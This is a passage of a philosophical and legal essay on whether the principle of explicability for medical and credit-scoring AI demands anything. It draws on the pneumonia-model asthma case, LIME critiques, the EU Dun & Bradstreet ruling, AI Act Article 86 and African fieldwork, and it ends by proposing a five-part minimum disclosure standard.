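In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) supply a theory to go with London's examples. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. Most people are justified in believing that they have just seen their sister, though few could say how they recognise her. Computational reliabilism applies this view to algorithms. If a system that recommends chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in believing that the dose it recommends is right.

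Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations don't remove opacity. Suppose program A classifies skin cancers, and a second program, P, reports that A relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole. A doctor who accepts this report needs some reason to think it is true of A. If P is opaque too, she has the same problem with P that she had with A. This is a good objection to many add-on explanations, including the heat maps that hardly change when researchers scramble the network. It is a much weaker objection to the readable pneumonia model of 2015, because the curves a doctor reads are the model itself, not a second program's report about it.

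The answer then depends on what makes an algorithm reliable, and Durán requires more than high performance. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, quotes Durán's later definition, which requires people to specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators". These come from formal methods, performance measures, the competence of experts and the research culture around the system. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe how developers test a system on its training data and then on new cases, compare it with competitors and predecessors, and consult experts at every stage of the design.

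The role of experts makes this standard stricter than a test of accuracy. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would fail this standard because experts have reason to think that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

The pneumonia network, however, would have passed most of these checks. Its developers had tested it on patients whose records were held back from training and compared it with seven other methods, and clinical experts had picked the variables. The comparison did not expose the problem with asthma, because all eight methods had learned from the same hospitals' records. The experts recognised that problem only after a different program had produced a rule they could read.

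Durán and Jongsma consider reliable knowledge necessary but not sufficient for acting, since the doctor still has to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They point to the gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

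### Sixty patients with asthma

A test of accuracy can mislead in the pneumonia case. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 patients come to hospital with pneumonia, 200 of them have asthma, and 60 of those 200 would die if doctors sent them home. If an opaque model labels all 60 low-risk, these errors lower its accuracy by only 60/10,000, or 0.6 percentage points.

Suppose the opaque model makes 740 other errors, so that it is right about 92% of the patients. A readable model gets the 60 asthmatics right but makes 900 errors elsewhere, so it scores 91%. The opaque model has the higher score, but if the readable model's 160 additional errors are all unnecessary admissions, the choice is between 60 deaths and 160 unnecessary admissions. The readable model is then better if a death is more than 160/60, or about 2.7, times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

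So far this is an objection to relying on a single number, and a defender of testing can accept it. A tester can weight errors by how harmful they are and score the model separately on asthmatics, where 60 errors among 200 patients would be hard to miss.

But all of this assumes that she knows which patients would have died at home, and the hospital's records don't contain that information. They show what happened after treatment. The 60 asthmatics went to intensive care, and suppose that 57 of them survived. A test on the records compares each label with the patient's recorded outcome:

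| Label the model gives the 60 asthmatics | Errors about who can safely go home | Errors according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 60 | 3 |
| High-risk | 0 | 57 |

On these records, the label that would kill all 60 patients appears to be 95% accurate, and the label that would save them appears to be 5% accurate. If $x$ stands for what the hospital knows about a patient, the test measures how well the model estimates

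$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{usual treatment})$$

whereas the decision to admit depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{sent home})$$

A million more records of the same kind would only make the estimate of the first probability more precise. Weighting the errors wouldn't help much either, because 57 of them no longer count as errors in the test. A separate score for asthmatics would look reassuring for the same reason.

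London discusses the real case and replies that the network was "actuarially correct". It correctly estimated how likely patients were to die under standard care, and the mistake would have been to use those estimates for admissions. London holds that hospitals should validate a system for the specific decision it will inform. This reply is consistent, since it means the held-back records were never evidence of reliability for deciding whom to admit. But it also makes evidence of reliability harder to recognise, because somebody has to notice that the system was tested on a different question from the one the hospital needs answered, and the score doesn't show this.

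### What would have exposed the error

A trial could have measured the right probability by randomly assigning some patients to be admitted or sent home on the model's advice and the others to usual care. But some asthmatics would die because they were sent home, and their deaths could still go unnoticed in the results. With 500 patients in each group, the invented figures imply about three such deaths in the group that follows the model. Just under 11% of the patients in the real records died, or about 55 in 500, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about seven. Three additional deaths would not stand out unless someone examined the asthmatics separately. Running the model without showing doctors its advice would be safer, but it would not reveal the problem with asthma, because asthmatics would still get intensive care.

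Subgroup analysis might also have exposed the problem if the analyst had compared average predicted risk. Asthmatics' was lower than other patients', and a doctor who saw that would have asked why. Comparing error rates would not have revealed it. An analyst who didn't think to check asthma could still have found the pattern by going through all 46 variables, which would take an afternoon. Checking every pair of variables would take 1,035 comparisons, and dangerous patterns can involve more than two variables.

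Anyone who inspects a readable model sees the curve for asthma along with all the others, whether or not they suspect a problem with it. Theunissen and Browning doubt that an explanation would have helped. They argue that a list of the most predictive features would have put asthma at the top and left the doctors as puzzled as before, because no single variable stands for "aggressive treatment". They propose that engineers and doctors work closely together, so that the doctors learn what level of care the predictions depend on. But in the real project it was useful that the rule looked wrong, because that led the researchers to consult the doctors.

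Of these methods, only inspecting the model gives a mechanistic explanation. Comparing predicted risks gives something close to a counterfactual explanation for a whole group, since it shows how the output changes with asthma. The trial gives no explanation, but it is the only method that directly measures the harm. A large enough trial could therefore take the place of explanation in principle, but inspecting the model is far cheaper and puts no patient at risk.

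### Good scores in real clinics

A system can also pass a fair test and then do badly in use. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In real clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system was much less accurate on them or could not read them at all, which made it a burden to the nurses.

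Theunissen and Browning argue that an accuracy score means little to a doctor without what they call an *institutional explanation*: an account of what the designers were trying to achieve, which data and experts they used, how they tested the system in practice and when someone will audit it again. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many hospitals used an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think relying on it was defensible at first, when doctors had little else to go on, but no longer defensible eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

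This seems right, and it requires no mechanistic explanation. But it might not have been enough in the pneumonia project, where the general warning that the records covered only inpatients gave nobody a reason to look at asthma.

How people respond to a system also matters. Buijsman reviews experiments on this, including one in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. In a study by Yin and co-workers, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Hatherley and colleagues similarly argue that patients may do better with a less accurate system that their doctors understand, in which case a prejudice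 in favour of accuracy could itself be lethal.

It is less certain that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that importance scores and counterfactuals have produced little or no improvement in most experiments. Participants who received them also got no better at predicting the system's outputs, so he concludes that these methods fail to give people understanding, not that understanding is useless. That may be true, but his case then depends on a few studies with more encouraging results. In two of them, researchers designed explanations that made the system's answers easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers. In another, people solved puzzles with a chatbot, and those given only answers relied on it more than those also given explanations, even after its accuracy dropped.

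An explanation can help someone check a puzzle answer without describing the network. These results are therefore evidence against giving professional users only an output and a score, but they don't show that such users need a mechanistic explanation.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues for explainable systems on grounds that don't depend on whether they improve results. Da Silva (2023) sets out this argument and rejects it in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. The argument rests on *public reason*, an idea associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. According to this idea, people whose decisions affect others' vital interests must be able to justify those decisions with reasons the others can accept as legitimate, even if they don't share a religion or outlook.

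Maclure grants that individual judges and doctors may be opaque, but says they work within institutions that compensate for this, such as courts and administrative review. He thinks no comparable institutions exist for opaque AI, and that researchers can't translate a piece of such a system's code into justifications that people can assess. He therefore wants the law to require organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

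Da Silva replies that medicine already has the institutions. Before a tool reaches patients, it may have to satisfy a research ethics board, several stages of clinical trials and a regulator's review of its safety and efficacy. Canadian provinces often also assess quality and cost before paying for a treatment. At each stage people give reasons that others can challenge, but nobody has to explain how a drug such as lithium works. If public reason requires only reasons for *permitting* a system, trials and audits can provide them even when nobody can explain the system. Requiring an account of how the system operates would set a stricter standard than medicine has ever applied to drugs. Da Silva wants stronger evidence than regulators now ask for, and he confines his defence to "at least lower risk" tools.

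That is a good answer to the question of which systems a government may allow, but a person can also ask for the reasons behind a decision about her. Suppose a hospital refuses a woman an intensive care bed because of her risk score. She may accept that the scoring system has passed excellent trials and still think it is wrong about her. Da Silva relies on a widely used standard for rationing health care that includes a right to appeal, but an error rate would give the woman little to argue against. The hospital could ask a doctor to reconsider her case without the score and to give reasons. Those reasons, rather than the trials, would meet Maclure's demand without any mechanistic explanation.

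### Unexplained tools and automated decisions

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) analysed 34 publications and found neither a consensus in this debate nor a trend over time. They think many of the arguments for explainability mistake an unexplained tool for an automated decision, or assume that using AI means using nothing else. They reject black boxes that decide autonomously, partly because patients could not understand or appeal the decisions. But a doctor who consults a black box alongside other evidence can still give her own reasons. She already follows clinical guidelines, and about half of their recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence.

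The distinction is sound, and it explains why giving the woman's case to a doctor would help. It is less useful when the doctor mostly defers to the tool. A doctor who saw "low-risk" beside an asthmatic's name would probably have overruled it, but would have had no reason to overrule a rating based on a pattern nobody had noticed. Blackman and Veerapen themselves cite a finding that clinicians "struggle to consistently distinguish between accurate and inaccurate AI predictions".

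They also argue that requiring explainability can never improve the best accuracy available. If $E$ is the set of explainable algorithms for a task and $A$ is the set of all algorithms for it, then $E$ is part of $A$, so

$$\max_{a \in E} \text{accuracy}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \text{accuracy}(a)$$

This is true, but the two sides can be equal, and the inequality compares the best algorithms that could exist, not the ones a hospital can choose from. Buijsman notes that empirical studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The inequality also doesn't help if the hospital measures accuracy on records like those in the pneumonia project.

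Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems at a distance from the final decision. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommends tests but doesn't make the diagnosis. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis entirely by the test results. In a breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined mammograms independently, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged her. A health insurer lets software approve claims but sends the doubtful ones to employees who decide without its help, so a person can explain every refusal.

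If a hospital applied the screening design to pneumonia, it would admit everyone whom either the doctor or the network considered high-risk. The doctor would admit the asthmatics, so the network's error about them would do no harm. But the hospital could never send home anyone the doctor wanted to keep, and treating more patients at home was a main aim of the project. Buijsman's approach has fewer drawbacks when an AI is used to add tests or approve benefits than when it is used to decide who can do without them.

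### Intelligibility and accountability

Test results show how well a system works, but intelligibility is about how it works. A patient can learn that a system is right in 94% of cases like hers without learning anything about what it responds to. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that their solution to opacity "makes no attempts to solve it". Reliability evidence therefore replaces the intelligibility part of the principle rather than satisfying it. London's view also goes further than the flexible reading, which requires other kinds of explanation where a mechanistic one is missing.

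The records that accompany a well-tested system can make it a little more intelligible. Theunissen and Browning discuss a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. A doctor can know that it learned from images of skin, that doctors also judge melanoma largely by its appearance, and that most of the images showed light skin. This gives her a rough idea of how the system works and when to doubt it, but she learns it from records of how people built the system, not from its test score.

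Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, argues against giving up intelligibility. He rejects the idea that "whatever heals is right", and holds that explicable systems improve direct contact between patients and physicians and, in the long run, help science learn from medical practice. The claim about science is open to dispute. Radical mastectomy shows the danger of trusting plausible explanations, and Blackman and Veerapen note that researchers can study how a black box's outputs vary with its inputs.

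His point about patients and physicians is harder to answer. Theunissen and Browning report an anecdote about a woman whose cancer had been removed after gruelling chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make a recurrence much less likely, and her doctors pressed her to have it. They could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable on, when anyone had last evaluated it or what factors it had used. She had to weigh its prediction against the misery of the treatment. Most of what she lacked was evidence of reliability, though, and only the factors would have helped explain how the system reached its prediction.

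Reliability evidence does more for accountability, because it provides a standard by which to judge people's conduct. Da Silva thinks a provider should be liable for using a tool on groups for whom nobody has validated it, whether or not anyone understands why it fails on them. Suppose a hospital had used the pneumonia network and an asthmatic patient had died at home. An inquiry could establish that nobody had tested the network for deciding admissions, and could hold the managers who deployed it responsible, without examining its weights. A test result doesn't assign responsibility by itself, so the hospital or the law has to specify in advance who is responsible for what.

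The inquiry would be harder if the hospital had tested the network properly and the patient's low-risk rating was one of the errors expected from the test results. Perhaps nobody would be to blame, as when a well-tested drug harms someone. But somebody would still have to decide whether the death was an isolated error or the first sign of a pattern, and find out why the network had given that rating. If the developers couldn't find out, the hospital would have to choose between withdrawing the network and waiting for more cases.

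## Does so flexible a principle still require anything?

Suppose a network rates a patient low-risk, he dies at home, and the developers can't find out why it gave that rating. The hospital can still give his family test results, records and a doctor's opinion, and on the flexible reading that may be all the principle of explicability requires. But a company can always disclose something, so if almost any disclosure is enough, the principle forbids almost nothing.

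The objection can be put in four steps:

1. On the flexible reading, a company may give different explanations at different levels of use, and none of them has to be mechanistic.
2. The flexible reading sets no lower limit on what counts as an explanation.
3. Every company can tell people something about its system, if only that it uses advanced statistics.
4. So no company ever violates the principle.

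A defender of the principle has to say that it requires some minimum. The EU's expert group left that minimum open when it listed "other explicability measures" for black boxes, because it didn't specify how much of them would be enough. A proposed minimum has content only if some real practice fails to meet it, since a rule that only imaginary practices could break would change nothing. This test is easy to pass, and a principle that passes it may still not forbid the right things.

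### Three conditions

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that explainability can be a moral requirement, and even more so a legal one, only if explanations meet three conditions. An explanation should guide action, so that a rejected applicant knows what to change. It should give the actual reasons for the decision, and it should support judgements such as blame and resentment. Babic and Cohen think the leading methods often fail on all three.

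Their main target is LIME, a program that explains an opaque model by building a simpler one beside it. Let $f$ be the opaque model and $x$ the applicant. LIME makes up many altered versions of her application, runs $f$ on each, and looks for a simple model $g$ that gives similar answers:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered application and $z'$ is the same application described in terms a person can read. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for applications close to hers, so $g$ has to be most accurate there. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models, and $G$ is the set of simple models allowed, usually weighted sums. The result $\xi(x)$ might show how much the test score and the grade average each counted. A related program, SHAP, also gives each input a contribution and adds them up.

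Babic and Cohen try this out on an invented law school that admits students by their college grade average (out of 4) and their score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test (out of 180). A readable weighted sum misclassified nine of the 150 made-up applicants, and a small neural network misclassified six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that closely follows the network's curved boundary near the average applicant.

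An applicant with a test score of 175 is far from average. According to the line, she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network accepts her only with at least 3.4. If she relies on the line, she may apply again with 3.2 and be rejected again.

Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would draw a new line for each applicant, but they think this makes matters worse. In their example, the school has rejected two students, and the line that explains each rejection would have admitted the other student. If the students compare notes, they will conclude that the school misled at least one of them. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and compare them to turning someone down by saying that men under six feet are out of the question, then seriously dating a man of 5′8″ a month later.

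That comparison is a little unfair to LIME. The dater states a false general rule, whereas a line fitted near one applicant describes how the network treats people with scores like hers. Lines fitted near different applicants can differ and still be accurate, just as a hill can be steeper on one side. The explanation becomes false when the school presents the line as the rule it applied. Labeling the line as a local approximation would fix that, although the applicant still wouldn't know how far from her own scores she can trust it.

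### Which substitutes does the charge affect?

Babic and Cohen limit their criticism to LIME and similar methods, so it doesn't automatically apply to everything that the flexible reading allows.

A counterfactual explanation avoids most of this problem. If the school changes the grade average on her application to 3.4, reruns the network, and the network admits her, then "you would have got in with 3.4" is true of the network itself, with no second model involved. Babic and Cohen do not object in principle to letting applicants try out different scores on the real model, though they expect only limited benefits. The answer may be out of date once the school retrains the network, but a published formula can go out of date too.

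Justifying reasons are more vulnerable to the objection that the principle requires too little. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a bank with an opaque model can justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score, a low income or a short work history, whether or not it led to the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of two navy pilots, one flying behind the other. The pilot behind has to know when the one in front will slow down. If the leader slows because of thick cloud but explains it by the distance between the planes, which would also have been a good reason, they may collide the next time they meet cloud.

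The example works against Hadfield, but it proves less than Babic and Cohen want. The pilot behind needs a true statement of the conditions under which the leader slows down, and a tested counterfactual is such a statement. He doesn't need to know what goes on in the leader's head. So if explanations must guide action, they have to be true about the system's behaviour, but not necessarily about its mechanism.

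Requiring explanations to be true about behaviour is already enough to rule out some versions of the flexible reading. A principle that accepted any respectable reason would be empty, because almost any decision can be matched with one. It could even hide discrimination, since each explanation can be acceptable by itself while the pattern of decisions is racist. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never cites it when the defendant is white.

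In Babic and Cohen's example, a court clerk doesn't know why the judge refused a prisoner parole. He notices that everyone who got parole that morning had passed a high school equivalency exam, and he tells the prisoner that the exam was the reason. Babic and Cohen would prefer him to admit that nobody knows why the judge decided as she did, and then to list grounds on which the decision can be defended. A defender of the flexible reading can accept this, because it still allows justifying reasons as long as nobody presents them as causes.

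Babic and Cohen are stricter with software than with judges. People often can't find out their own motives, so it makes no sense to demand that they do. With a readable model, we can see how it actually reached its output, so they think we shouldn't tolerate invented reasons from software. This only helps where a readable model is good enough for the job, and they don't want a general ban on opaque ones. Instead, they propose that organisations use a readable model unless there is some evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. For allocating donor organs and for criminal justice, they would consider prohibiting opaque models even if the alternatives were somewhat less accurate.

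They leave the condition about blame mostly for later work. That condition depends on their view that people can properly resent an algorithm. Under the principle of explicability, accountability falls on people, and we can often judge a manager's conduct from what she knew about a system when she approved it.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) goes further, arguing that people's reasons for wanting a right to explanation require something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. Her conclusion may be right for people who want the system's actual reasons, but it is too pessimistic for those who only want to know what to change.

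### Ten euros a month

European law already requires explanations without fixing their form, so it can help test whether such a flexible requirement can bind anyone. If companies can breach this duty, then leaving the form open doesn't by itself make a requirement empty. A legal duty still doesn't prove a moral principle, because parliaments sometimes pass unwise laws and judges interpret the text they are given.

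Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person ask an organisation that uses her data whether it makes automated decisions about her, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The article covers at least those decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Its wording is very flexible. The judges who interpreted it observed that "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version and to "relevant" in the Romanian one.

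The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's software assessed her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose anything more.

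It had told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Some invented numbers show how little that reveals. Suppose the agency rates a customer's age, sex and address from 0 to 100 and takes the average. Someone with 90, 90 and 30 gets

$$\frac{90 + 90 + 30}{3} = 70$$

and someone with 100 for everything gets 100. The agency could truthfully tell both of them that it weighted their data equally. The customer with 70 would learn nothing about the 30 for her address, which is the only thing worth disputing.

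In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the law by failing to give CK meaningful information or at least explain adequately why it couldn't. The agency still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough. CK challenged that decision in a Viennese court, which appointed an expert. He thought that the agency should give her the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. He also wanted it to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had reason to check it, because the information the agency had already sent her suggested that her credit was very good, while the refusal was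 based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law required. The Court of Justice answered that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and it has to show her which of her data the agency used in the decision. The judges reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR rights to express their view of it and to contest it.

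A company can't meet the duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete mechanistic explanation can therefore fall short of what the law requires. The Court also held that complicated operations don't relieve the company of its duty to explain. For credit profiles, the judges suggested that the Viennese court could find a much simpler, counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible. It would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

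There is some tension here, because the Court describes a right to an explanation of how "the mechanism" of the decision functions and insists on the principles *actually* applied, but a counterfactual doesn't reveal the procedure. Two lenders can reach identical scores by different steps. The tension hardly matters for a score calculated by a formula, which the agency knows and can summarise, but it would matter for an opaque network. The judgment doesn't discuss what a company must provide when its own developers can't say which principles the network applied. On a strict interpretation, the company may not use such a network for these decisions, while on a looser one, tested counterfactuals and an account of the data used are enough.

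The Court also dealt with trade secrets, which could have made the right worthless. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of it the person gets to see.

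So the demand is binding, though it leaves the form of the explanation open. Neither an uninformative reply nor a raw formula satisfies it. But CK's case also shows that vagueness makes the right harder to rely on. She won in 2019, and more than five years later judges were still working out what she was entitled to. O’Shaughnessy (2023) describes a related difficulty in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*. He concludes from case studies of law and policy that the techniques researchers have developed are often too complex, uncertain or restricted for what lawmakers and courts need in practice.

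### Has Article 86 started to apply?

The EU's newer law, the AI Act, is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human being made with an AI system's help. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation took "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, other than under point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a case like CK's could come under this article as well as under the GDPR.

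The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, not on the system's maker. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That wording doesn't require an account of the system's internal steps. But a bank that told an applicant only "our software assessed you" would fail, because it would have left out the main elements of the decision.

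It is hard to determine when people can use this right. The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86 to apply, as for most of its provisions. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm White & Case. For systems listed in Annex III, it postpones to 2 December 2027 the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties that follow. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amending law neither rewords nor postpones it, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

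In practice the right probably gives people nothing yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. If a system was already in use before that date, the amended Act applies to the organisations that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Those responsible for systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps its old scoring system unchanged might therefore stay outside Article 86 well beyond 2027. Until Article 86 applies, someone in CK's position has to rely on the GDPR.

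### Lean cows and unnamed developers

A principle that binds a credit agency in Vienna might still be of little use elsewhere. Carman and Rosman (2020) considered whether researchers should adopt the principle of explicability for AI in Africa. They took seriously the worry that it might be one more imposition of outside values on a continent with a long history of them. They concluded that the principle can contribute to responsible development that is sensitive to African interests and values. They added that working towards explicable systems can help researchers with some of the computational problems of machine learning.

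This argument concerns what the principle could do, and it doesn't show that any research group has changed its practice because of it. The practical benefit gives groups a reason to follow the recommendations, but it also makes the principle less necessary, since a group that wanted better models would pursue that benefit anyway. But if Carman and Rosman are right, a flexible principle can generate specific recommendations for a setting its authors did not have in mind, which an empty one could not.

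*A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) provides cases for checking this. Effoduh spent twenty months, with breaks, doing fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa, mainly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and met people who used AI tools in their daily work. Hardly any of them had received an explanation of how the tools reached their results.

Kenyan herders used an app that examined photographs of cattle for signs of disease. It regularly classed their Boran and Sahiwal cows as undernourished. These breeds are small and lean because they walk long distances to graze and need less feed. The ideal weights the app displayed were similar to those of larger Western breeds such as the Holstein. The herders suspected that the app didn't suit their animals, but they had no way to confirm this or tell the developers. Some found it hard to justify buying the supplements the app recommended,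 even where the advice may have been sound.

Effoduh reports that currency dealers in Nigeria's capital used an app that forecast black-market exchange rates. Customers wanted to know where the forecasts came from, and the dealers wanted at least to tell them who had built the app, but couldn't find out. He also reports that none of the credit-scoring tools he came across in the region could take into account the reliability people show by paying regularly into a *chama*, an informal savings and lending group common in Kenya.

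These users mostly lacked information about what the tools had been built for and whom they could ask, not a description of a neural network. Effoduh found a more successful arrangement in Tanzania, where a women's health organisation used software to interpret ultrasound videos of pregnancies. The software sometimes flagged concerns or changed its assessment between scans without explanation, and some women became worried or stopped trusting it. The staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the developers for training and learned about the data and the software's performance and limits. Afterwards they sat with the women, explained the results in Swahili, pointed out possible errors and told them when they needed a follow-up.

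According to Effoduh, this helped the women understand and trust the system. He offers observations rather than measurements, and he doesn't discuss the risk that a midwife will explain the software's output wrongly. She can explain why a certain measurement matters in pregnancy, but unless the developers have told her, she doesn't know why the software changed its assessment. Her experience makes it easy to give a plausible but false reason, so she needs to be willing to tell a woman that she doesn't know.

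### A minimum

These arguments and cases suggest a lower limit for the flexible reading. The following minimum is a reconstruction, and none of the authors proposes it as a set. Where a system significantly affects someone, she and any professional who uses it should be able to get five things:

- **True statements of purpose and limits:** what the system is for, what sort of data it learned from, and where its makers know or suspect that it does badly.
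- **Grounds for contesting the decision:** which of her data the decision used, and either a tested counterfactual or justifying reasons that she can dispute, clearly labelled as such.
- **Test evidence for people like her:** results for the relevant group, on the decision that the system actually informs.
- **A named responsible party:** a person or organisation that she can reach and that has the power to correct the outcome.
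- **An admission where no explanation exists:** a plain statement that nobody knows why the system produced this output, instead of an invented reason.

Each item excludes something that people have actually met with.

| Item | A practice that fails it | Does the item need the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Scoring the credit of *chama* members without telling them that the tool ignores those savings | Not for known limits, though it can help to discover others |
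| Grounds for contesting | Dun & Bradstreet's reply that it had given the data equal weighting | No, if someone has tested the counterfactual on the system itself |
| Test evidence | Giving herders a cattle app with no indication of how well it works on their breeds | No, unless nobody can run the right test |
| Responsible party | Selling forecasts through an app whose users can't find out who built it | No |
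| Admission | Ultrasound software that changes its assessment and gives neither a reason nor a warning that none is available | No, but someone has to have looked for an explanation |

The principle can therefore be flexible without being empty if it includes this minimum, but it is empty if the company can choose what to disclose. Defenders who praise its flexibility without setting a limit haven't answered the emptiness objection.

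Naming someone is useless if that person can't change anything. The currency dealers wanted names mainly to impress their customers, and a famous developer who never answered complaints would have satisfied them without making anyone accountable. The minimum is meant for decisions that matter. Both EU laws restrict their rights to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and hardly anyone needs test evidence and a complaints officer for a film recommendation. The minimum isn't enough for developers and auditors, who have to look for harmful patterns that nobody has reported yet.

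A company could use the admission as a loophole by picking an opaque model because it is convenient or hard for competitors to copy, then announcing that nobody can explain it. It would still owe the other four things, so the admission wouldn't excuse it from much. A defender can narrow the loophole further by adopting Babic and Cohen's default. The company would then have to show why an opaque model suits the task better than a readable one, and a habit of using neural networks wouldn't be a sufficient reason. This makes the principle stricter than most defenders of flexibility have proposed, but it still allows opaque systems where there is a good case for them.

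The test evidence is the hardest item to apply. It would rightly have prevented the Pittsburgh group from using its pneumonia network to decide admissions, because the records covered only inpatients. But the readable models were trained on the same records, so applying the item strictly would rule them out too.

A defender who thinks the group was right to go ahead with those models, because doctors could read and correct them, has to allow an exception. When the right test would mean sending home patients who may be in danger, a mechanistic explanation that experts have checked may partly make up for the missing evidence. None of the five items requires a mechanistic explanation as such, but for some decisions, a hospital that can neither run the test nor read the model will have no acceptable way to use the system.

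## Is explicability a principle, or only a means to other principles?

Each of the five items in the proposed minimum is useful for something else, such as avoiding harm or contesting a refusal. Some critics infer that explicability isn't a principle. They agree that doctors and companies often have to explain their AI systems, but they think the four principles of bioethics already create every duty to do so. Adams calls this the reductionist critique.

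The dispute is partly about who has to justify what. If explicability is only a means to other principles, as critics argue, someone who demands an explanation has to show that beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy or justice requires one. If it is a principle itself, she can demand an explanation without showing this, and an organisation that can't provide one has to say why that is acceptable.

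### What radiologists owe their patients

Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2022), in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, make the critique in detail for one medical specialty. They wanted to know why associations of radiologists and radiographers ask for AI that people can understand, and which ethical principles those associations appeal to. In October 2020 they searched a medical database for the associations' position papers on AI and kept seven of the 97 results.

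All seven papers mention the opacity of AI systems, but otherwise their reasons vary. Canadian radiologists feared a public backlash. The concern in a joint European and North American statement is whether patients and doctors can trust the systems. The French radiologists hold that a diagnosis needs a justification, so a physician who can't explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use it, even as a second opinion. None of the associations names the four principles as its framework. The European Society of Radiology appeals instead to the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

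Ursin, Timmermann and Steger then work out which of the four principles would support these demands. By explicability they mean that a doctor must make some effort to help the patient understand the information, as well as not hiding it.

Most of the associations' reasons are about preventing harm, so non-maleficence supports most of the duties. AI systems make mistakes that people can't easily foresee or detect, and the radiologist remains responsible for the diagnosis. To protect her patient, she has to understand how the system reached its result and be able to question it. She can also tell manufacturers that she needs systems she can explain, because she can't do her job properly without them. Under beneficence, she should also check whether using the system benefits the patient.

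Respect for autonomy requires informed consent, and a patient can't give it unless she understands what the doctor tells her. Explanations also matter for a reason unrelated to choosing a treatment. A woman with an incurable disease may want to know what is wrong with her and how the doctors found out. If they don't bother to tell her, they fail to treat her as someone who can understand information about her own life.

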